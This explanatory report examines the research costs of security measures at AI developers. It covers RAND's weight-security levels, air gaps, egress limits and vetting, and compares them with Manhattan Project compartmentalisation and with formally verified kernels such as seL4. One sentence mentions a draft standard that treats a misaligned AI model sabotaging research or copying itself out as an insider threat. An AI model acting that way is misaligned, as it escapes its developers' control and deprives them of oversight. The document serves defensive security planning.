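# The cost of security measures at AI developers and their effect on research output

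## What security at an AI developer involves and how it costs time and money

A rival firm or a foreign intelligence service might want to steal finished models, or the knowledge of how to make them, from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To prevent theft, a company can lock rooms, disconnect networks from the internet, check the backgrounds of its staff and restrict who may see what. All of this costs money, and much of it also takes up research time, because researchers have to go through entry checks, wait for approvals and work without tools that the security team has banned.

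Developers need to know how much research output they lose to security measures when deciding how strict to be. Weak security may let a competitor take years of work, but a developer with very strict security may fall behind competitors that accept more risk. Hardly anyone has measured this loss at an AI company. Better records exist for older fields, such as wartime physics, work at nuclear laboratories and research on dangerous pathogens.

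### The assets and the attackers

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out that someone who stole the weights would need little else to run the model. The thief would need computing power and the model's architecture, the structural plan fixed before training, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. However, the weights of a leading model already filled terabytes in 2024, so they are slow to copy and fairly easy to keep in a few known places.

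Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, are harder to locate. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe how they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and how some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight is not a working model, as stolen weights are, but a thief with enough computing power and good engineers can apply it to every model they build afterwards.

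RAND sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers a system can withstand.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
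| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

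RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures drawn up with help from more than 30 experts, which includes all the measures from the levels below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a matching scale for insights, called the insight security levels.

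In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers from AI companies, data centres and government, wants to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft of requirements, also counts a misaligned AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. Even SL2 confines weights to servers, but in *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI given after the RAND scale appeared, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops.

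### The measures

The strictest secure rooms follow American rules for a SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, where the US government keeps its most closely held intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows. Shielding prevents a listener outside from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off, and people may not bring in wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules to AI offices and data centres. People enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

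Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only what their task requires. A researcher who works on training data, for instance, might not know how a neighbouring team speeds up the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting insights, since no single server holds them all. Compartmentalisation limits how much one spy or talkative employee can give away.

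An air gap separates a computer network from the internet and all other outside networks, so data crosses only by a deliberate step, such as carrying a checked disk from one side to the other. In one of RAND's two designs for SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave the isolated network each month, and several people must approve each removal. The design in the SL5 draft puts model development and training behind the air gap and the weights in smaller, stricter enclaves within the isolated network.

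An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network. It works because a model's weights are much larger than most of the results a researcher needs to take out, such as a table of scores. For SL4, RAND suggested using cables or other hardware so slow that all connections together could release only about 5 per cent of the volume of the weights in a year. A less strict option, at SL3, gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte. Such caps do little to protect insights, because a few lines of text can convey an insight and are too small for any cap to block.

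Under the two-person rule, a second authorised person must approve or watch a sensitive action. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying a full set of weights requires the consent of several people, including a senior executive. The SL5 draft extends the rule to secure rooms, where two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

Vetting means checking staff before granting them access and at intervals afterwards. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a background check for every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the model weights. A company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5.

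When a developer vets software, its security team keeps a list of approved programs, and the computers can run nothing else. The SL5 draft requires every piece of code to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs inside the weight enclaves. This rules out interactive coding there, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types the next. Quick experiments are easier to run on the wider network around the enclaves.

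### Five kinds of cost

Construction and equipment are the most visible costs. A developer that wants a shielded room pays to have it built, and one that links two secure sites under the SL5 draft buys encryption devices from two suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

Security staff cost money every year. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. For SL4 it is about 100 people or more, at least ten of whom have dealt first-hand with hacking operations by capable states.

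Introducing a security measure causes a one-off delay. Much of the software that researchers use to find faults in a model, or to study how it works inside, gives them full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. A team that depends on such software has to rebuild it around a restricted interface before its research can continue.

Other measures add time to every task after they are introduced. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that several people have a chance to notice anything malicious. An engineer who then finds a mistake in the approved change must submit a correction and wait at least another 24 hours.

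Security measures can also prevent some research altogether. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits on data leaving an enclave may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. In that case, a researcher with a promising idea for such a run would never try it. Research is also lost when staff in different compartments can't have the conversations that would have led to new ideas, and when a candidate takes a job elsewhere because the vetting is too intrusive.

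Delays caused by security measures can stop some experiments from being run at all. A researcher will wait a day to start an important experiment, but may not bother with a speculative one that would have taken ten minutes on an open network. It is hard to measure how often this happens because researchers rarely record the experiments they decided against.

### Why a retrofit can cost more

A retrofit is a security measure added to a building, system or organisation already in use. For example, a shielded room needs a shell without gaps, so a builder converting an ordinary office has to open the walls and deal with every pipe, cable and air duct that runs through them, while its staff work elsewhere. In a new building, the architect can design the shell first and plan the ducts around it.

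Software poses a similar problem. Popular machine-learning platforms rely on so many outside components that, in RAND's judgement, they would probably fail a strict security review. A developer would have to make a very large effort to secure them or write its own replacement. A young company could use the replacement from the start, but one with years of research code built on the old platform would also have to adapt that code, and its researchers would have to learn new habits in the middle of their projects.

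Security features in AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models, take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer who is not involved while the manufacturer is planning a chip cannot gain influence over its design later. They also argue that the parts of SL5 that take longest, including buildings and hardware, cannot be retrofitted at short notice.

The argument for building early is about time, and building early is not always cheaper. A developer that builds for SL5 and never faces the kind of attacker it is meant to stop has spent the money for nothing, and one that builds to a first draft of the requirements may have to rebuild when they change. As a middle course, the SL5 Task Force proposes that developers do the slow work in advance, so that they could put full protection in place within six months of deciding to.

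### What a security budget leaves out

A security budget covers buildings, equipment and the salaries of guards and security engineers. It leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for approvals, because their salaries count as research spending whether they are waiting or running experiments. The accounts also have no record of experiments that were never run.

The amount of research lost to security does not necessarily rise and fall with the amount spent on it. The 24-hour wait for code changes costs almost nothing to introduce and may slow a team every week. Spending can also reduce the loss. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. RAND argued that well-designed interfaces, which let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, would ease much of that conflict. Such interfaces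 take skilled engineers to build, but a developer that pays for them may lose less research than one that spends little and denies most of its staff access.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much security measures would disrupt work. Some thought that egress limits would barely disturb legitimate work, while others expected severe harm to it and doubted that the limits would stop a thief. In general, the experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that threatened productivity, collaboration and working culture. Their judgements were informed, but no AI developer had yet tried most of these measures at full strength.

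A slowdown factor measures the time lost to security. It is the time a piece of research takes with security measures divided by the time it would take without them. A factor of one means security makes no difference, and a factor of two means the work takes twice as long. The time without the measures is hard to know, because nobody carries out the same project under both conditions. Estimates have to rely on similar work elsewhere, records from before a measure was introduced, or somebody's judgement.

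The factor also depends on which piece of research the estimator chooses. Waiting a day for approval adds little to a training run that lasts months, but it makes a one-hour test take many times longer. A researcher with other work to do may lose little of that day, even though the test finishes a day late. An abandoned project has no finishing time, so the factor leaves out the lost research unless the estimator finds another way to count it.

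## The Manhattan Project: dividing information among scientists

Some of the oldest testimony about ideas lost to secrecy comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge in September 1942. Physicists in Chicago developed nuclear reactors, plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the explosive form of uranium from the common one, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Groves kept each site largely ignorant of the others' work. Several of his scientists thought this delayed the project, and one of them, Leo Szilard, estimated the delay at eighteen months, according to newspaper reports.

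### Groves's rules

According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the whole project. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors.

Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that his rule was for each person to know everything the job required and nothing else. He believed that this made the project faster as well as safer, because people kept to their own tasks and worked towards a weapon instead of following their scientific curiosity. Like the complaints against the system, this was one participant's judgement.

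He based his rules for the press on his belief that intelligence organisations learn a great deal by piecing together published scraps. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he ruled out publishing anything that would disclose vital information or draw attention to any phase of the project. He worried most about newspapers and magazines that might reach an enemy agent or a reader who knew enough science to guess what was going on. Compartmentalisation applies similar reasoning to what employees know.

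Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had also ordered Groves to produce the bomb as early as possible and to save every day he could. Groves in turn told everyone on the project to report to him directly if something seemed likely to delay completion by a day or more. But a worker who did not know what a plant was for would have had trouble recognising such a delay.

### The colloquium at Los Alamos

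J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists from different divisions could hear about one another's problems. Groves and other officers objected at first but later accepted it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, who worked at the laboratory, recalls that every staff member could attend, that hundreds did, and that Oppenheimer let them discuss everything. But the colloquium was only for people above a certain level of training. The young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines did not know what their numbers meant.

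The openness was also limited to the laboratory itself. Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment with strict controls on outside contact, where the staff lived on a remote mesa and left their letters unsealed for the censors. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar trade with the air gap in their design for AI developers.

Diven counted the colloquia among the most important things at the laboratory. His recollection shows that scientists valued exchanging information, but he could not compare Los Alamos with and without the colloquia, and he gave no estimate of the time they saved.

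### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the University of Chicago, had been among the first to see that an atomic bomb might be possible. On 10 December 1945 he testified before the US Senate's special committee on atomic energy. Leviero reported in the *New York Times* article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that Szilard blamed an eighteen-month delay on the compartmentalisation of scientists, which had stopped them putting "2 and 2" together. The Associated Press reported the delay as "at least" eighteen months.

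The eighteen-month figure is a paraphrase in both reports. When a senator asked how much delay secrecy had caused, the Associated Press quoted the reply that the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess". The first test took place in July 1945 and the first attack in August, so the delay by that estimate was fourteen to seventeen months.

Szilard's argument concerned uranium-235, the light form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction and makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey studied how to separate the light form from the rest. From the autumn of 1940 the rules prevented the two groups from talking freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they did not realise that separated uranium-235 would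 make a bomb small enough to be practical. British physicists, who could discuss both halves of the problem, worked this out, and their government told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard told the senators that if the Americans had seen this in the autumn of 1940, they would "most likely" have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard had already set out much of this in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a February 1944 memorandum for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over. The memorandum is a better source than the press reports because Szilard named particular losses and wrote while the work was still under way. He also listed delays that had little to do with secrecy.

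| What went wrong | Time lost, by Szilard's account | Cause he named |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists were slow to see how pure plutonium had to be | Six months | A ban on his discussions with the physicist Edward Teller |
| Nobody tried a better way of making uranium metal | From 1941 to the middle of 1942 | Urey's project had the necessary compound, and Szilard did not know |
| The Army chose an engineering firm that could not do the job | Four months | Officials overrode or ignored the scientists |
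| An experimental reactor went to Tennessee instead of the Chicago area | Five months | A committee's decision about the site |

These months cannot be added together, because some delays overlapped and others affected only one of several routes to a bomb. Szilard thought the largest loss was the methods that nobody invented because the people who might have invented them lacked the basic facts. He conceded that he could not evaluate this loss.

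His account of the missed discovery is weaker than his list of smaller delays. American physicists had known about fission since January 1939, so they had more than a year and a half to make the discovery before the ban began. Many of them were not looking for it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications of their science that they hardly realised what needed doing. Even Fermi, who came from Italy, had little interest in bombs and cared mainly about whether a reactor would work when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in 1941.

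Secrecy was only part of the reason Urey lacked the crucial number. Szilard and a colleague had measured in 1939 how readily uranium-235 splits, but Szilard never wrote up the result because, he said, the restrictions had discouraged him. Such rules can do harm by lowering morale as well as by stopping scientists from sharing results.

The restriction that Szilard considered most damaging began almost two years before Groves took charge, when civilians still ran the programme. The Associated Press report makes this less clear by blaming Army officers.

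The missed discovery also cannot account for eighteen months by itself, because less than a year passed between the autumn of 1940 and the British message in the middle of 1941. It could account for that shorter period only if every later step, including the construction of the factories, would have happened earlier by the same amount. Money was short until the end of 1941, and Szilard himself complained that this had held up the industrial work.

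Szilard was also not a neutral witness, given the hostility between him and Groves. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, security officials recommended in June 1943 that the Army stop watching him, but Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". Szilard's examples still show in detail how a missing fact in one laboratory could hold up work in another. But his figure of eighteen months is a guess about how history would have gone, made by someone with strong views on the people responsible.

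According to Leviero, Szilard complained that American scientists could not discuss plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process than the American one. But the Canadians may have found it because they were working separately, in which case the restriction helped.

### Questions without their context

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory called another problem the "question-answer game". The chemical company du Pont was building the Hanford reactors from a Chicago design, but it kept its engineers apart from the Chicago physicists. Szilard explained that if somebody asked the physicists only for a safe distance between reactors, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and recommend ten miles. If they had known the whole problem, they would have weighed safety against the concrete, labour and time that such distances required. The site needed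 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway. Company boundaries caused much of this separation, so not all of the expense can be attributed to security.

At Oak Ridge, people who lacked context took too few precautions. Richard Feynman, who led a small group of theorists at Los Alamos in his twenties, told the story in a humorous lecture that the podcast Talking About Organizations dates to 1975, thirty years after the events.

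Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Oak Ridge staff kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit, but the Army refused at first because its policy was to keep information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

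The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. According to Feynman, a hundredth of that amount in water could start a reaction with enough radiation to kill the people nearby.

Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to deliver them. He found that Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. An officer asked him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel in charge thought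 for five minutes and agreed. The Oak Ridge engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

Feynman told the story for laughs and probably polished the dialogue, but the physics is sound, and it shows why instructions given without reasons fail. A rule limiting the number of boxes in a room does not cover boxes in the room next door, but someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls can work out that those boxes matter too. The restriction took five minutes to lift, but nobody had noticed the danger until Segrè discovered it by chance while visiting about something else.

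### The computing group

In Feynman's other story, Los Alamos used IBM business machines, which added and multiplied figures on punched cards, to predict how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had picked young soldiers with engineering ability to operate the machines but had told them nothing about the work. They completed three problems in nine months.

Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer obtained special permission for him to tell the soldiers what their calculations were for. They became excited, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They completed nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate of one every three months. Feynman said that explaining the purpose of the work was all he had needed to do.

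By his own account, other things changed as well. The previous head, Stanley Frankel, had designed the system but stopped supervising anyone because he had become absorbed in making a machine print a table of arctangents that the laboratory already had. A new manager might have raised output considerably without telling the soldiers anything. The group also began to run two or three problems at once, using cards of a different colour for each, to keep the machines busy. Some of these improvements came from soldiers who now understood the work, so subtracting the gains from them would not isolate the effect of secrecy.

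The size of the increase is uncertain too. Later in the lecture, Feynman recalls a colleague reminding him that the group was finishing "nearly two problems a month", which is closer to six times the original rate than nine. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says he cut the time for each calculation from three months to less than three weeks, making the work at least four times faster, though its account may be based on his. Because the problems overlapped, each one took longer than the monthly rate suggests. When the colleague asked for one result within about a month, Feynman first told him it was impossible. The group managed it by putting every other problem aside and correcting errors on small decks of cards while the main deck kept moving.

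A woman who worked at Los Alamos as a human computer told the Nuclear Museum that she did "a tremendous number of calculations" and asked no questions. She knew only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly. She gave no figures for her speed, so her account does not refute Feynman's. It suggests that a brief statement of the purpose may have been enough to motivate some people, although Feynman's soldiers needed to know more to improve the method.

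Feynman's factor of nine is the closest these accounts come to measuring the slowdown, but he had no comparison group that worked under the same new manager without being told what the work was for. The figure comes from one badly run team doing routine calculations, so it is weak evidence about a whole laboratory.

### The speed of the whole project

The project was fast, even if compartmentalisation hindered it. Goldberg notes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that the Los Alamos scientists designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. Goldberg thinks Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many components the project depended on.

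If the factories set the date of the first bomb, a physicist could lose a month to secrecy without delaying it. In February 1944, four months before the Hanford plant was due to start, engineers had still not worked out how to seal 50,000 pieces of uranium in aluminium cans to keep cooling water out. But a better method of separating uranium might have made the bomb ready many months earlier, and Szilard believed that freer discussion would have led to such a method.

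People close to the work were poor at predicting how long it would take. The British report of July 1941 that spurred the Americans on estimated about two years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but the bomb took four. Szilard thought in 1944 that German bombs made with centrifuges might be the first in action, but Germany never built one. His guess about the spring of 1944 could be similarly far off.

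The project's speed does not show whether compartmentalisation harmed the work or, as Groves believed, helped it. The government also gave the project enormous sums and priority for scarce materials and people, and nobody ran a second project with the same resources and open discussion to compare it with.

### The spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Feynman once borrowed Fuchs's car and learned only later that Fuchs had been using it to take secrets to Santa Fe. Szilard was therefore wrong about his own colleagues when he argued that withholding information from leading scientists gained nothing, because no scientist in history had betrayed the government he worked for in wartime.

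Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). By 1950 it was clear that several Soviet spies had penetrated the project. Wellerstein concludes, in a talk summary published by CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, that the security regime had many goals besides keeping information from foreign powers, and that it met some and "utterly failed" at others.

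Compartmentalisation offers little protection against a spy whose job requires the secret. It may have limited what spies elsewhere in the project could pass on, though nobody can count the secrets it protected this way. The colloquium at Los Alamos weakened this protection by letting staff physicists such as Fuchs hear about work well beyond their own. *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, draws on the project's rate of spies for its estimates.

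The existence of the laboratory also leaked. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a secret town in New Mexico led by a "2nd Einstein". Wellerstein explains in WQXR's *Manhattan Project* that the reporter pieced the story together from rumours in Santa Fe and worked out that Oppenheimer was in charge. Groves had feared that people would combine scraps of information in this way.

Inconvenient rules could also weaken security. Feynman recalled that, after the war, armed guards patrolled the vault that held the Los Alamos documents. Frederic de Hoffmann, who decided which of them the laboratory could declassify, grew tired of running to the vault and back, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman found the office open one Saturday and opened all nine cabinets with the same combination, 27-18-28, which he had guessed from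 the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

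## High-assurance software: the VAX security kernel and seL4

By the late 1960s, the US armed forces and their contractors kept some secrets on computers that several people could use at once from different rooms. Groves had kept groups of scientists apart by controlling their travel. On a shared computer, two groups' files were in the same memory and only software separated them, so the software had to stop users who tried to get past it.

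High-assurance engineering requires strong evidence, such as formal proof or independent evaluation, that a system meets its security requirements. At first, this seemed likely to add little to a system's cost. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes a 1967 estimate by Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that a properly designed system would probably cost at most 10 per cent more than a barely acceptable one, though he had only sketched how to build the properly designed one.

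Insecure software was expensive too. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that no existing computer could safely hold information that some of its users had no clearance to see. Without such a computer, an organisation has to run separate machines, take turns on one, or clear every user for everything on it. The panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme to end it.

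### The steps of high assurance

Developers of high-assurance software start with a security model, an exact statement of the rules the system must enforce. The best known, the Bell–LaPadula model, gives every user and file a level such as secret or top secret. A program may not read a file above its user's level. It also may not write to a file below that level, because it could then copy top-secret data into a file that users without top-secret clearance can read.

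Designers then put the code that enforces these rules into a trusted core. Every attempt to reach data must pass through the core, other programs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse completely. Major Roger Schell of the US Air Force called such a core a security kernel. If the kernel works, a fault elsewhere in the operating system cannot give a user access to a forbidden file.

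The next step is a specification, which describes how the kernel responds to each request. A design proof shows mathematically that the specification obeys the security model. A code proof shows that the program does what the specification describes. Without a code proof, engineers rely on structured testing, in which they test each of the kernel's functions against the specification. Tests alone cannot prove that the program follows the specification, because an operating system has far too many possible states to test them all.

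Independent evaluators then examine the design, the documents and the tests. In the United States, the National Computer Security Center, a part of the NSA, did this work. The definitive version of its criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in 1985. Its classes ran from D, for systems with little or no protection, to A1, which required a design proof made with approved software tools. A1 did not require a code proof. Officials had expected to add a class A2 that would, but they never did.

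Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, wrote in 1985 that a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had shown that the running program implemented it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that a code proof was worthless if the specification was wrong. He thought proofs were most worthwhile for finding flaws in the design.

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. It grades the strength of the evidence separately from the number of security functions, so a simple product can reach a high level.

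An evaluation applies to one version of a product. When the developer changes the product, somebody has to work out which evidence still holds, and a large change may require a new evaluation. Neumann complained that by the time evaluators finished with a system, its vendor was three or four versions ahead.

### Two to six lines a day

The Orange Book left out code proofs because so few people could produce them. The Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, was one of the few early projects to finish one. Judging by that project, a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

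Design proofs were also slow. In 1985, Honeywell's secure communications processor, SCOMP, became the first system to reach A1. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, with roughly as many lines of trusted software outside it. The proof tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand.

Some of the trouble came from how companies organised the work. The System Development Corporation, a software contractor, first gave its programmers formal specifications that they could not understand. It then hired skilled mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The programmers departed from the agreed design and finished first, and the mathematicians ended up writing their specification from the finished code. A proof based on such a specification cannot show that the programmers built the wrong thing.

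The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the design documents and code checked by the mathematicians, who found problems early. They still had to write and prove each specification about three times on average before the level of detail was right.

Development of Blacker began in 1984, and it reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The evaluation must have overlapped with much of the development to fit within those seven years, so it probably delayed Blacker by less than five years.

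Government rules made the work harder. Developers had to convert approved proof tools to run on Multics, the large shared system that the evaluation centre used, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, the defence official who had campaigned for the centre, complained that the conversions had used up everybody's energy without advancing the technology.

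### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading American computer maker, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so a customer could keep secret and unclassified work in separate virtual machines without replacing all the software. Digital aimed for an A1 rating.

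A feasibility study in 1982 had a favourable result, and a research prototype was running by 1984. Full testing by outside users did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, about five times the number of lines in SCOMP's kernel. Proving the code at two to six lines a day would have taken roughly 40 to 110 person-years.

A1 required only a design proof, but Digital did not finish the specification for that either. The full specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long. The developers admitted that they had never properly integrated the formal work with the programming, a difficulty the System Development Corporation had also had. They were still confident that the kernel could earn the rating and described the outside test as highly successful.

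Digital's team moved all its own development onto the kernel and found the response time adequate. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers were logged in to a single computer, editing text and building software. This is evidence that a high-assurance system could support a busy engineering group with deadlines, but it comes from the people who built the system and does not show how much faster the same computer would have run without the kernel.

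### Why Digital cancelled it

Digital never sold the kernel. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and cancelling the project was a better business decision than shipping an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough potential customers.

The State Department's export controls on systems in the top two Orange Book classes were so strict that Digital expected to lose sales even to close NATO allies. This cost came from the rating Digital was aiming for, and an ordinary operating system would not have incurred it.

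The kernel was also out of date. The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save development time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users criticised the omission. Many customers had meanwhile given up shared computers for individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but it did not believe sales would cover the cost of the extra development.

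If the VAX security kernel had been ready in 1985, its hardware would have been newer and more customers would still have wanted a shared machine. High assurance was one reason for the delay, but nobody can tell how much time it added because Digital did not build an ordinary version for comparison. Part of the delay may have come from the difficulty of writing any virtual machine monitor.

*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) treats the kernel's layered design and its approach to access control as lessons for later virtual machine systems, so the engineering could still be useful after the product had failed. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the US government moved from paying for secure systems to evaluating commercial ones. Under the newer policy, a company had to pay for the assurance first and hope that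 customers would cover the cost.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with the class below, so the company gave up formal proof and aimed for the lower class. Government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement, because the secure products were older and more expensive than their competitors. Low sales raised the price of each machine further.

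An AI developer that built a secure kernel for its own use would not have to find customers for it. But if its engineers spent eight years on a system for one generation of processors, it would have the same problem with ageing hardware that Digital had.

### seL4

A microkernel contains only what an operating system cannot safely leave to ordinary programs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. File systems and most device drivers run outside it. In their review of twenty years of work on the L4 family of microkernels, Heiser and Elphinstone describe one member, seL4, as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The Orange Book never required this kind of proof of a system's code.

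Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA reported the seL4 proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine for general tools and methods and 11 for seL4 itself. It ran to some 200,000 lines, and a computer checked every step.

Counting only the 11 years, the team proved between three and four lines of C per working day. Including the work on tools lowers the rate to about two. Both figures are close to the estimate from the Encrypted Packet Interface about 25 years earlier, although an operating-system kernel is harder to verify because its parts depend heavily on one another. Better tools had made a harder proof possible but did not much reduce the effort per line.

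Klein's team also used a standard formula based on program size to estimate that a conventional team, offering no special assurance, would have needed about four person-years for a kernel like seL4. Klein's team expected that it could build and prove another kernel in eight person-years, two for the kernel and six for the proof. The slowdown factor in labour would then be two, compared with between five and six for the first kernel, including the tools. The team had just spent years becoming expert in the method when it made this forecast, so a new team would probably take longer.

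Testing removed some defects from the C code before the proof began, and the extra labour of the proof exposed well over a hundred more.

The cost of later changes varied a great deal.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
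| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12 per cent of the prototype's code and added another 37 per cent | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

The reply permission changed few lines of code but broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The team had to revise these assumptions and prove them again everywhere, which took far more work than the number of changed lines would suggest.

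Formal verification suits a microkernel, whose function changes little for years, but it would suit research code badly. A researcher trying a new training method may rewrite a central part of the program in the morning and discard it by evening, when work on its proof would hardly have begun.

### What the proof leaves out

The 2009 proof by Klein and colleagues shows that the C code behaves as its specification describes. They assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, introduced no errors, and that the assembly code, startup code and hardware were correct. By 2014 they had extended the proof to the compiled program, so that users no longer had to trust the compiler, and had proved that the kernel enforces its rules on access and information flow.

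Devices such as network cards often read and write memory directly, without the processor checking each step. The access proofs assume that these devices are switched off or the software controlling them is trustworthy. This matters for AI because accelerators routinely move data the same way.

The proofs also leave out timing. Two programs sharing a processor can sometimes signal to each other by making it alternately busy and idle, or one can learn something about the other from how long its own work takes. Designers found similar hidden channels in the first security kernels, and removing them all was impractical.

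A perfect kernel would also not stop someone with permission to read a secret from leaking it. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had authorized access to them at Los Alamos, so a computer checking permissions would have let him read them.

### If AI writes the proofs

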